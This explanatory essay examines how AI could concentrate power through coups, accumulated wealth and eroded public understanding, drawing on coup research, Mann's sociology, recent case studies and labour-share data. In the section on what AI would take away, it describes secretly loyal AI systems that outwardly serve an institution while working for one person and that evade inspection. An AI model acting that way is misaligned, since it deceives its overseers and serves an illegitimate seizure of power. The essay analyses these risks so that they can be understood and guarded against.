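# How military, economic and epistemic routes to concentrated power reinforce one another

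## What are the three pathways, and when is power concentrated?

Extreme power concentration means that a very small group of people makes all the important decisions and nobody else can effectively contest them. Dictators have come close to this in individual countries, but never worldwide. Researchers now study it as a possible result of advanced AI. AI systems may eventually do the work of employees, officials and soldiers, and a group that controlled enough of these systems would need other people's consent less.

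These researchers describe three pathways. The first is a power grab, in which someone takes control of a government, army or company outside its accepted rules, by force, deception or abuse of office. The second is wealth, where some people or firms grow so rich that institutions cannot restrain them. The third is the loss of epistemic capacity, meaning people's ability to find out what is happening, judge it and coordinate in their own interests. A fortune can finance a coup, and a badly informed public is slow to notice one, so a pathway too weak to concentrate power on its own might do so with help from another.

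### Power and its concentration

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the sociologist Max Weber (1922) defines power as the probability that an actor can carry out his will despite resistance, "regardless of the basis on which this probability rests". The definition therefore applies equally to a general's, a billionaire's and a broadcaster's hold over people. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs draw on Weber in describing power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others.

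In *The Sources of Social Power*, the sociologist Michael Mann distinguishes distributive power, which some people hold over others, from collective power, which people gain by cooperating. AI could greatly increase collective power while most people lose their share of distributive power, so material comfort would be poor evidence that people still had a say.

*Extreme power concentration*, by Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, is one of the few accounts that try to cover the whole subject. She wrote it for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers. She begins with the present, when over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day and almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. Yet more than two billion live in electoral democracies, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, and no company earns as much as 1%. Walmart, the largest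 company by revenue, takes in about $680 billion, or roughly 0.6% of the world's $110 trillion GDP. Even that overstates its share, since revenue includes what Walmart pays its suppliers and GDP counts only value added.

By extreme concentration Hadshar means that a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. Stead and Hobbs set three conditions instead:

- AI enables a single actor or small group to acquire power, whether economic, political, military or epistemic.
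- The group uses that power to disempower a majority of people severely.
- The disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

These definitions disagree in some cases. If an emergency committee ran the whole world for a year and then dissolved itself, it would meet Hadshar's condition for that year but not Stead and Hobbs's, which requires entrenchment. If one regime kept 60% of humanity in permanent subjection while the rest governed themselves, Stead and Hobbs's definition would cover it, but Hadshar's, read strictly, would not, because some important decisions would still be made elsewhere. Hadshar treats permanence as a probable consequence of concentration, not as part of the definition. It seems better to include it, since a bad government that people can remove is a familiar and smaller problem. Her requirement that the concentrated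 power cover all important decisions is also worth keeping, because it excludes a power that is merely dominant.

Neither account defines "very small" precisely. In *New 80k problem profile*, the post presenting her article, Hadshar reports that some people in the field worry about one ruler or a handful, while others would include hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power. She adds that some see little point in separating rule by a few humans from rule by AI systems, though her own subject is human rule.

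### How the pathways connect

The power grabs Hadshar describes include AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses military AI systems in place of troops who might refuse to take part. Her economic forces include the intelligence curse, the idea that a government living on revenue from AI loses its self-interested reason to serve its citizens, and the possibility that one country or company outgrows the rest of the world combined. She calls the erosion of epistemic capacity "epistemic interference". The term covers deliberate acts, such as secrecy and manipulation, as well as change too fast for anyone to follow.

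She thinks one of these might be enough, but she worries more about combinations, because they "could be mutually reinforcing". 80,000 Hours names three links:

- Power grabs over leading companies or governments make it easier to amass wealth and control the flow of information.
- Concentrated wealth makes it easier to gain political influence and prepare a power grab.
- Damage to people's ability to understand and coordinate makes it easier for the powerful to enrich themselves and to take over institutions.

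That makes five of the six possible directions of effect. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a version of the sixth, from wealth to epistemic capacity. At present, rich people who want to find something out have to pay others to work on it at human speed. If they could buy millions of fast AI copies instead, they would understand events much sooner than everybody else. A magnate who buys newspapers creates a similar gap by controlling what everybody else can read.

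An invented scenario in the profile, which is an illustration, not evidence, shows how the pathways might mix. A company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029 and gets three of the nine seats on a government council that controls American AI development. By 2032 AI companies supply most federal tax revenue. By 2035 Apex and one other company control the systems that news analysis, official briefings and personal AI advisers all pass through. The executives could seize the council outright but have no need to. In a case like this, it might be hard to say, even afterwards, which pathway had concentrated the power.

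Hadshar calls her account an "interim overview" and warns against reading it as a consensus view. She supports the links between the pathways with argument and historical analogy, but does not measure them. She describes epistemic interference as the "least well-studied" of the three, and found surprisingly little when she looked for concrete accounts of how it could happen. She still suspects that it has an early point of no return, because people who can no longer make sense of events will probably lose every other contest too.

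### Mann's four sources of power

In an older sociological model, Mann (1986) distinguishes four sources of power. Ideological power comes from the human need for shared meaning, norms and ritual. Economic power comes from producing, distributing and consuming what people take from nature. He later defined military power as the social organisation of concentrated lethal violence. Political power is the centralised regulation of a territory, and in his usage only states have it.

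Mann's sources of power match the three pathways only roughly. Wealth corresponds to economic power. A power grab usually targets political power, often by military means, although a takeover of a company by deception targets an economic organisation. Ideological power fits the epistemic pathway least well. Mann uses the term for religions, nationalisms and other creeds that move people to commitment and sacrifice, but a population could keep its creed while losing any reliable way to learn what its government was doing. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) separates epistemic power from narrative power and lists both beside economic, authoritative and physical power. The pathways also differ in kind from Mann's sources, which are means that people use to reach their goals. The pathways describe how a few people might come to hold those means.

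Mann says the sources have a "relative degree of autonomy" because the networks of people that form around them have rarely coincided. Creeds and markets spread beyond the borders where a state's authority ends. Economic change is slow and cumulative, while ideologies tend to surge in a crisis and then settle into routine. Someone at the top of one network may therefore have little influence in another. Military coups are evidence of this separation, since an army with no autonomy from the state could hardly act against it.

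Some critics think Mann distinguishes too many kinds of power. The historian Perry Anderson objected that the state has no distinctive power, only a mixture of force and belief, and the sociologist Gianfranco Poggi identified lethal force with states rather than militaries. If they are right, military and political power are nearly the same thing, which would fit the single category of the power grab. Mann answers that states, once they exist, constrain social life in ways that force and belief do not explain. He adds that many armed forces answer to no state, including guerrillas and the East India Company's private army.

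The sources of power are partly independent, but Who Rules America?, a university website that summarises Mann's model, stresses that holders of one kind can turn it into any of the others and that none is ultimately primary. The pathways can be linked only because the sources are distinct and people can convert one into another. Without conversion, an advantage would stay where it began.

Mann also holds that no single source of power can determine the overall structure of a society, because the most effective power combines command with the diffuse pressure of markets and beliefs, and reaches many people while keeping a strong hold on each. This counts against any claim that one pathway is enough. The sources have sometimes merged, as economic and political power did in the Soviet state, but Mann treats such cases as exceptions and still finds it useful to distinguish the sources. However,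 all his evidence comes from societies that depended on human labour, and the argument about AI starts by assuming that societies no longer do.

### Why the powerful have needed other people

A general needs soldiers who will fire, a minister needs officials who will carry out orders, an owner needs workers, and a treasury needs people with incomes to tax. Any of these people can check a leader's power by refusing, complying slowly, or talking to a journalist. According to 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon takes 1.5 million to run. Leaders of large undertakings have had to convince many people that the work was good or at least tolerable. Secrecy weakens this check, because people can't object to work they don't know they are doing. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers didn't know that they were building a bomb, so their cooperation didn't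 show whether they approved of one.

Stead and Hobbs describe two ways in which AI could remove the need for cooperation. In the first, which they call unitary leadership, a head of state no longer depends on a coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn against him, because loyal AI systems carry out his instructions directly. A company head could dispense with board members and executives in the same way. In the second, human redundancy, everyone else loses the leverage that came from their labour, their part in markets, their military service and the need for their cooperation in government.

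An AI workforce, in which many copies of AI systems do the work of human employees, officials or soldiers, also grows differently from a human one. Today, a billionaire who wants more work done has to find willing people with the right skills, and beyond a certain size, organisations gain little from extra staff. Hadshar argues in her interview with 80,000 Hours that a billionaire could turn money into AI labour far more directly, by paying for more copies and the hardware to run them. A hardware shortage could slow this growth, but the billionaire would not need to find people willing to do the work.

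It is less clear how many people an AI workforce would have to replace, because the powerful often need only that others don't resist. 80,000 Hours cites the 1967 coup in Dahomey, where 60 troops were able to overthrow President Christophe Soglo because other forces did not intervene. Partial automation might therefore be enough in some places, while in others a few people in the right positions could still block a seizure of power.

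The argument also depends on unequal access to AI. If everybody had AI systems of similar quality, human capabilities would rise together and power need not concentrate. Hadshar expects access to be unequal because the rich can buy more computing power and developers may keep their best systems to themselves. She accepts that the order of automation could help. If office work is automated first, manual workers may gain leverage for a time, and they could use it to strengthen institutions.

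Lost cooperation explains power grabs and concentrated wealth better than it explains epistemic interference. Replacing officials and employees removes potential whistleblowers, but very fast change, or dependence on AI advisers that subtly favour their makers, would impair people's judgement even if everybody kept their job.

### Three scales, and two senses of "enough"

People can become dispensable within one firm long before they are dispensable across a whole country, so it matters which scale a claim is about. In one organisation, a chief executive or a faction may control the AI workforce so that colleagues cannot stop them, but courts, customers and the government still can. In one state, a small group may control the government and its means of coercion, which leaves other states and foreign companies as the outside checks. If a group controlled most of the world, almost nobody would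 remain outside to apply pressure.

Only concentration on that widest scale meets the full definition. 80,000 Hours points out that no institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions, so a group that seized one institution might still be far from deciding everything. A power grab in the United States or China could lead to world dominance if the country also led in AI development, but one in a small state without that lead would probably stop at its borders.

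"One pathway is enough" could also mean either that a pathway can start the process alone or that it can finish it alone. A pathway starts the process alone if, from today's distribution of power and with no earlier success on another pathway, it gives a small group an advantage that others cannot readily undo. It finishes the process alone if it takes a group that is already far ahead to control that nobody can contest. A pathway is sufficient alone only if it does both. A coup against a government that already relies on two companies for its revenue and information might finish the process without having started it. A company with a large lead in AI might start the process but fail to finish it because it loses an antitrust case.

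Hadshar says that a power grab could be an incremental step towards concentrated power or the final one. Economic forces might give one country or company more political power than everybody else combined, but unless it was already very centralised, a handful of individuals would still have to take control of it. She thinks epistemic interference alone probably does not lead to extreme concentration. It weakens resistance to whoever is gaining power but does not give anyone control of an army or a treasury. The experts she consulted disagree about which pathway matters most, and her colleague Tom Davidson, who has worked on AI-enabled coups, considers power grabs more central than she does.

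## Is a power grab enough on its own?

A military coup is the most direct kind of power grab, and roughly half of all attempts fail. The best-known explanation is that the outcome depends less on who has more guns than on what officers outside the plot expect each other to do. A plotter therefore needs many people he never recruited to help him, or at least to do nothing. The main argument that a power grab could one day be enough on its own is that AI would remove this need.

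### Why officers join the side they expect to win

The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coups for *Seizing Power* using 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000. He rejected two common views, that a coup is a battle won by the stronger or more skilful side and that it is a violent election among officers won by the more popular side. The historian Danny Orbach summarises Singh's reasons in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017). Both sides in a coup want to rule the country without ruining it, so they avoid heavy fighting. Most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana told him that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They were thinking of themselves and their soldiers, and they wanted to be on the winning side.

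Singh therefore analyses coups as coordination games, which he defines as situations where "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, his model is the battle of the sexes, a standard game in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which is better.

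In a hypothetical coup, officers A and B each command a unit near the capital. A sympathises with the plotters and B with the government, but both would rather be on the same side than fight each other.

| | B joins the coup | B stays loyal |
|---|---|---|
| A joins the coup | A gets 3, B gets 1 | both get 0 |
| A stays loyal | both get 0 | A gets 1, B gets 3 |

Let q be the probability B assigns to A joining. Joining is then worth q to B, and staying loyal is worth 3(1 − q), so B joins if q is above 3/4. By the same calculation, A joins if he thinks the chance of B joining is above 1/4. If B initially thinks A is as likely to join as not, he stays loyal. If a broadcast then persuades him that the chance is 80%, joining is worth 0.8 to him and loyalty only 0.6, so he joins a coup he opposes, even though his preferences haven't changed.

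This is why coup plotters try to seize the radio station. In Singh's view, they should use it to announce that they have already won and that everyone who matters has joined them, rather than to argue that their cause is just. Officers who believe the announcement will make it true. Beliefs about who is winning can also work against plotters. In Moscow in August 1991, the senior commanders backed the coup and had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were isolated and that their troops were deserting. The plotters came to doubt that anyone would obey them and called off their attack on the parliament.

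Rank matters for the same reason. Singh divides attempts into those led from the top of the army, usually by generals, those led by the majors and colonels who run the fighting units, and those led by junior officers and enlisted men. He finds that the chance of success rises with the rank of the leaders, since a senior general can use his connections to make a coup look like a settled matter. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) reports that 238 of Singh's 471 attempts succeeded, or 51%. In the paper's own dataset of 477 attempts from 1950 to 2017, officers who already belonged to the political elite succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts, and all other officers in 29%. The paper sorts plotters by political position instead of rank alone, so its categories don't quite match Singh's. It counts Colonel Nasser as an outsider when he overthrew the Egyptian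 monarchy in 1952, but as an insider two years later, when he sat on the ruling junta and pushed General Naguib aside.

Francesco Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters wait until the odds of success justify the risk of punishment. If he is right, these success rates measure how much risk plotters will accept and are a poor measure of how secure governments are. A technology that made coups easier would then lead to more attempts but might not raise the success rate much.

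Reviewers have also found cases that fit Singh's theory badly. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized the state broadcaster, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach concludes that a single broadcast no longer decides the outcome in a country with many channels, and that Singh was too quick to dismiss civilians. In some of the cases Orbach has studied, ideology also mattered. In Japan in February 1936, some undecided officers were leaning towards the rebels until the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt, and hardly any officer would defy a man he thought divine. The Strategy Bridge's reviewer, Beth Rabinowitz, points to an attempt in Ghana in 1967 in which the plotters controlled the messages but still lost because loyal mid-level officers arrested them. Officers' beliefs about who will win seem to matter a great deal,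 but so do their duties and loyalties as they see them.

### What AI would take away

In all these cases the plotters had to deal with other people's judgement. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that sufficiently advanced AI could free plotters from this. They mean systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and cyber offence, and that can operate robots able to replace soldiers. They describe three risk factors, each of which removes a different human check.

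If a head of state's soldiers and officials were AI systems loyal to him personally, nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order. Strikes and civil disobedience would also lose much of their force. Forethought doesn't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, since there would be pressure to make them follow the law. But leaders do have legitimate authority, and it is hard to specify in advance what a system should do when the authorities disagree about what is legal. A war or other emergency could also cut short scrutiny of these systems.

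A human conspiracy risks discovery because it has to recruit members, and any of them might talk. Secretly loyal AI systems, which appear to serve an institution while working for one person, would remove that risk. Forethought worries that the head of an AI company could create such a system without anyone else knowing, that later systems built with its help could inherit the loyalty, and that some of those could end up in the armed forces. A general could then rely on them without having agreed to join a plot. Forethought accepts that no one can do this yet, since existing demonstrations of hidden aims in AI are basic and easy to detect. Much depends on whether the people who inspect AI systems can keep up with the people who build them. Inspectors might fall behind if the builder has better AI than they do.

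If one group had exclusive access to the most capable AI systems, its rivals would no longer be able to check its power, because with weaker AI they could not plan or defend themselves as well. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of leading developers, and automated research to widen a leader's advantage over the rest. Executives or officials inside the leading project might keep the strongest systems to themselves on security grounds. They could then develop weapons without employing people who might have exposed the work.

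The three risk factors also strengthen one another. Someone with exclusive access could more easily hide a loyalty in a system, and a secretly loyal system could do its best work for one person and give everyone else poor advice.

In Singh's terms, a loyal AI force changes the game in the table. If B's unit consists of machines that obey the plotter, the plotter has nobody in the second column to persuade, and B's fears, scruples and guess about what A will do no longer matter. The plotter wouldn't need to automate the whole army either, because the remaining human officers would still be trying to predict who was going to win, and a force that was certain to obey would strongly influence their prediction.

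A power grab of this kind is less clearly sufficient on its own. Secret loyalties work only while other people cannot find out what is happening, which is a loss of epistemic capacity. Exclusive access usually requires someone to have paid for enormous amounts of computing power, which takes wealth or a state's budget. Only a head of state with openly loyal AI forces comes close to a pure power grab, and that person already holds the highest office in the country.

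### Would armies adopt AI too slowly for this to matter?

Armies adopt new technology slowly because existing suppliers protect their contracts, procurement takes years, and officers distrust equipment they don't understand. If human soldiers stay in place for decades, they will still be able to refuse orders during that time.

Hadshar took up this objection in her interview with 80,000 Hours. She agrees that procurement can be very slow, but points out that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years, because the Americans believed they were racing the Nazis. She expects competition to determine the speed again, and accepts that the United States may move slowly if China does. Slow adoption doesn't reassure her, because an army that has put off new technology for years has not learned how to vet it, and she worries that adoption will be "slow, slow, slow, and then suddenly it's really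 fast". She would be more comfortable with a medium pace throughout. She cares most about how carefully an army deploys AI, and being careful may be hard even with plenty of time. If one company is far ahead, its own systems may be the only ones good enough to check its products. And a plotter who also had some control over information might need only a partly automated army.

This is a good answer to the claim that slow adoption makes us safe, but it is weaker as a forecast. The Manhattan Project gave an existing air force a new weapon without replacing the people who gave and received orders. An army that automated its rank and file would be changing its own structure, which officers have strong reasons to resist. Her point about partial automation also involves control of information, so it supports her view that the pathways work in combination more than it supports the view that a power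 grab is enough on its own.

### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea tried to take power from the top, where coups have succeeded most often, and failed in about six hours. He declared martial law in a televised address late on 3 December 2024. The military command then issued a decree that banned political activity, including the National Assembly's, and claimed control over the media. Soldiers and police went to the Assembly building.

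Yoon had announced martial law on live television, so the public knew about it before troops reached the Assembly, and broadcasters kept reporting. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his journey to the Assembly and asked people to come. Crowds gathered at the gates, and legislators got in, some by climbing the fence. At about one in the morning, all 190 members present, out of 300, voted to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it before dawn.

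Several people who could have helped Yoon did not. Hong Jang-won, then a deputy director of the intelligence service, testified that Yoon had told him to help round up politicians and that he had not done so. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the army's special forces, testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag legislators out of the chamber, which his soldiers never did. Cho Sung-hyun, a colonel in the unit that defends the capital, said he had told reinforcements not to cross the bridge towards the Assembly. Yoon disputed the accusations.

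The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025. The court attributed the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and to how passively soldiers and police had carried out their tasks. In February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court, ruling at first instance, convicted him of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison.

Part of this fits Singh's theory well. Yoon had access to the airwaves but did not use them to convince people that he had won, and the vote publicly showed every hesitating officer that he had not. Singh's low opinion of civilian action fits less well, since the crowds and the legislators gave each other time. The soldiers' slowness matters most for the question about AI. Hardly any of them mutinied, but they carried out their orders reluctantly and slowly, which a machine built to execute orders promptly would not have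 done.

However, a machine trained to put the constitution above the president's orders might have done better than the soldiers by refusing to enter the Assembly at all. A South Korean president can legally declare martial law in some circumstances, so the machine would have had to judge within minutes whether those circumstances existed. Forethought thinks designers will struggle with this sort of ambiguity. Automating an army need not make coups easier, but it moves the decision to refuse from the many people present on the night to the few who decided beforehand what the machines would obey.

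### Myanmar since 2021

Unlike Yoon, Myanmar's generals did take power, and their difficulties began afterwards. On 1 February 2021, hours before a newly elected parliament was due to meet, soldiers detained Aung San Suu Kyi and other civilian leaders in the capital, Naypyidaw. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, soon counted the coup as a success in *Myanmar coups are becoming more successful and more sophisticated* (2021).

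It was a successful coup by the usual standard. Albrecht and colleagues code a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for ten days, and the threshold in an older dataset they build on is seven. These thresholds are sensible for counting coups, but they don't measure whether anyone went on to control the country. Burkina Faso's first coup of 2022 also meets the standard. Singh explained in Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022) that officers overthrew the government on 24 January, and other officers, who thought the new ruler was failing against jihadist fighters, overthrew him on 30 September.

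In Myanmar the resistance came mostly from outside the army. Doctors, teachers, railway workers and bank staff stopped work. After soldiers shot protesters, some opponents took up arms alongside ethnic armies that had fought the state for decades. A joint offensive in the north-east took large areas from the military in late 2023 and captured the city of Lashio, including a regional army headquarters, in August 2024. The generals have since recovered some ground, including Lashio, helped by Chinese pressure on the groups that held it. When they staged elections from December 2025, they could not hold a vote in many townships.

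Myanmar's military seized the capital, the central bank and the state broadcaster in a morning, but it lacked the people to run and garrison a country that did not want it. In February 2024 it began to enforce conscription, and many young people fled abroad to avoid being drafted.

A government with enough capable AI would not have had this shortage. It could have kept the trains and hospitals running without the strikers and put machines in the garrisons. Myanmar therefore partly supports Forethought's argument, because the plotters ran out of the resource that AI is supposed to supply. But while a few reliable units can hold a capital for a day, replacing a hostile population's labour would have required automating most of the economy, including physical work in remote places. There will probably be a period, perhaps a long one, when AI makes power easier to seize but not yet easy to keep.

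### Companies and the people who work for them

A company has no army, and its leaders depend more obviously on their staff. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to do this, but within days more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within a week, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

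The staff's de facto power prevailed over the board's de jure power, much as officers decide the outcome of a coup. A researcher who resigned alone would have lost a job and changed nothing, but once most of the staff had signed the letter, it was safe for others to sign.

OpenAI's employees restored a leader against the board whose job was to oversee him, so this is not an example of employees restraining a leader. Staff can use their leverage to block a chief executive only if they want to, and their interests, which at OpenAI included valuable shares, may lead them to support him instead. A letter like *Pacing the Frontier*, of July 2026, is a milder way for staff to exert influence. Outsiders can learn from it what people in the laboratories think, but the signatories do not withhold any work.

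Employees' threat to leave gives them leverage only to the extent that the company would struggle to carry on without them. AI laboratories are now automating some of their own research. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI Builds Itself* that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, it reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. OpenAI announced the same month that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. All of this is self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led.

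None of these figures measures how many people a laboratory could lose and still function. A company where AI writes four-fifths of the code may still be unable to continue without the engineers who decide what to build and notice mistakes. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully needed a human to step in. In the short run, the remaining staff could even gain leverage, since each would be harder to replace.

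But there would be fewer of them, and a chief executive who can't easily buy off or intimidate 700 people might manage it with 20. Forethought expects the process to end with a handful of executives directing an AI workforce, and at that stage a mass resignation would threaten nobody. Outsiders would also lose their best source of information about what the company is doing, which is the people who leave or speak out. According to the laboratories' own numbers, that stage has not arrived, but after a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, it is hard to assume that it is far off.

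### How far a power grab reaches

Within one company, a power grab can already be enough. Founders and chief executives have pushed out boards and rivals without any wider change in wealth or public understanding, and automation would make their position safer. Courts, customers and the government would remain as outside checks.

Within one state, a power grab has often begun to concentrate power but has seldom been enough to finish the job. A small group with official positions and soldiers can take charge overnight, but it then has to keep other officers from doing the same and find people to do the country's work. Some coups in autocracies don't even entrench autocratic rule. Albrecht and colleagues find that in autocracies, a coup attempt by officers outside the political elite roughly doubles the chance of a transition to democracy in the next couple of years, while attempts by insiders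 have no clear effect on it. AI that replaced soldiers and officials would remove the most common reasons for failure, so a power grab within one state could plausibly be enough on its own. That would require systems well beyond those Forethought described as current in 2025, and they would have to be widely deployed already.

Foreign governments could still obstruct a power grab in a small country. When an apparent coup drove out Lesotho's prime minister in 2014, South Africa sent him back with an escort of armed police. Singh later attributed the attempt's failure to this intervention, not to public opinion in Lesotho. No foreign government could reverse a power grab in the United States or China this way.

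Control of one state is not control of the world. Forethought argues that a coup in the country with the most advanced AI, currently the United States and possibly China later, could let its leaders "effectively seize control over the rest of the world". This would require a lead over other countries that came from something other than the coup, such as faster technical progress or an economy that outgrew everyone else's. The coup would only decide who got to use that lead. Without such a lead, the new rulers would face other governments with their own armies and nuclear weapons, whose soldiers and officials had no reason to obey them.

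## Is wealth enough on its own?

A coup cannot by itself give a country the lead it would need to dominate the world, but economic growth might. If machines did most of the work, their owners would receive income that now goes to workers, without having to break any law. But rich people keep their property only while those with the power to take it choose not to, which limits how much power wealth alone can give them.

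### From wages to profits

Suppose a firm has $100 million a year left after paying for materials. It pays $60 million to staff, and the owners keep $40 million. AI systems then take over half of the staff's work for a fee of $10 million. Wages fall to $30 million, and if the firm's prices stay the same, the owners get $60 million. But if competitors can buy the same AI, they will undercut the firm, and customers will get much of the saving. If only one company sells AI that is good enough, it can raise its fee to nearly $30 million and take most of the gain. The staff lose income in each case, but who receives it depends on who faces competition.

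In the past, people who lost work to machines eventually found other work that machines could not do. Hadshar expects AI to take over that work too, and in her interview with 80,000 Hours she predicts "enormous returns to capital" as a result.

Capital is much less evenly spread than labour because people can accumulate it and leave it to their children, but they can't accumulate other people's capacity to work. According to the Federal Reserve's accounts of household wealth, the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of all shares and mutual funds, and the poorer half own about 1%. But that tenth is about 13 million households, far too many to count as a small group. Wealth comes closer to concentrated power where fewer people control a company than own it, for example because a founder's special shares carry most of the votes.

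In his essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Rudolf Laine uses "capital" to mean factories and data centres as well as money. He worries less about inequality between people than about society losing its reasons to care about people in general. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) describe a related shift, in which AI makes it easier to extract value from journalism, research and other information without paying the people who produced it. They expect that value to go to whoever has enough capital to exploit the information at scale.

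### What the figures show so far

American workers' share of output in the nonfarm business sector was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). In January, Fortune (2026) reported an average of 55.6% for the decade. Across the whole economy, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of income, down from a peak of about 58% in 1970, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. Domestic corporate profits made up a record 13.2%, compared with 9% in the year before the pandemic.

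AI probably explains little of the decline in labor's share of income, since most of it came before AI could have had much effect. Economists usually blame cheaper computing, foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of a few very productive firms. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), from the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics, compares the latest fall with earlier ones. S&P Global (2026) reports that it found much the same pattern, with the share falling within industries across the economy.

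Some of the decline in labour's share may not be real. In econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, Jared Bernstein discusses work by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that attributes about a third of the corporate-sector decline to tax changes that led owners to relabel their pay as profit. Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, argues that labour's share, corrected for customs duties, has not fallen since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. However, the economist Brent Neiman points out that American tax law cannot explain declines in other countries, or in Fortune 500 companies, where owners rarely pay themselves this way.

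Results outside the United States differ. The Brussels Times' *EU profit share falls to lowest level in four years, widening gaps* reports that in the European Union, where companies can buy much the same AI, non-financial companies' profits fell for a fourth year in 2025, to 39.8% of value added. The effect of AI is clearer in Taiwan, where employees' pay fell from 43.03% of GDP in 2024 to 41.27% in 2025, the lowest on record, according to the news site 聯合新聞網's *GDP分配兩樣情 受僱人員報酬占比探底、營業盈餘創高*. An official at the statistics agency said the AI boom had expanded the electronics industry, which needs a lot of equipment and relatively few workers. The boom therefore lowered labour's share without AI having to replace anyone. The official added that some of the profits reach households as dividends.

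Forecasts are more dramatic. In the most extreme of three scenarios published by Anthropic, labour's share of US income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030. Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* notes that Anthropic was then about to sell shares on the stock market on the promise that its AI could do a growing share of people's work, so it had an interest in large numbers. The article also cites a Financial Times estimate that Anthropic needs $600 billion a year in revenue, more than Alphabet earns, to give investors a 20% return. The leading AI laboratories currently take in tens of billions each. The five largest data-centre builders expect to spend over $800 billion this year, more than their operations bring in. For now, AI absorbs a great deal of wealth, and it is uncertain whether its owners will make a profit.

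Market shares show more concentration than revenues do, though mostly in places that get less public attention. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured each layer of the AI supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of a market. Two equal firms give 50² + 50² = 5,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. American competition agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

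| Layer | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19%, one firm | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63%, three firms together | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57%, one firm | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90%, TSMC of Taiwan | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | 99%, China | 9,804 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100%, ASML of the Netherlands | about 10,000 |

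The figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a platform that passes users' requests on to many models. Its customers have deliberately chosen to be able to switch between models, so the figure may well understate how concentrated the market is. Akimitsu also finds that the makers of leading models are increasingly concentrated by country, with an index that rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026 as the United States and China increased their lead.

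No single company or country controls all of these monopolies. ASML makes the machines TSMC needs to print chips but can't make chips itself, and American AI companies need both firms. Gallium makes up so little of a chip's cost that a price rise hardly matters, but it may be impossible to make the chip without it. China required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. Any company or country hoping to dominate by wealth would depend on suppliers in places where its money gives it no authority, at least until it could replace them.

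### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in the essay series The Intelligence Curse that a government might lose interest in its citizens, without anyone seizing power, if its revenue stopped depending on them. Governments build schools, roads and courts partly because educated and secure people earn more and pay more tax. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, schools would bring in little, while power stations for data centres would pay for themselves.

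The term "intelligence curse" refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. Many resource-rich countries are rentier states, which live on income from a narrow source and depend little on taxing their people. Drago and Laine think AI would give rulers even less reason to invest in their people than oil does. Oil runs out, so even a selfish ruler has some reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to staff its army and offices. AI would keep improving, and it could eventually do those jobs too.

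As a simple test, they propose watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022. In the United States, individual income and payroll taxes still bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue. By this measure, the curse has not started there.

The comparison with oil is weaker in the early stages of automation. An oil state sells most of its oil to foreigners, who will buy it however poor the state's own citizens are. AI companies sell largely to businesses at home and in other rich countries, whose customers are wage earners, so mass unemployment would hurt AI revenues too. Drago and Laine reply that companies could eventually trade land, energy, computing power and robots among themselves, without human consumers. That may be possible, but only in an economy much more automated than the one in which governments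 would start to neglect people.

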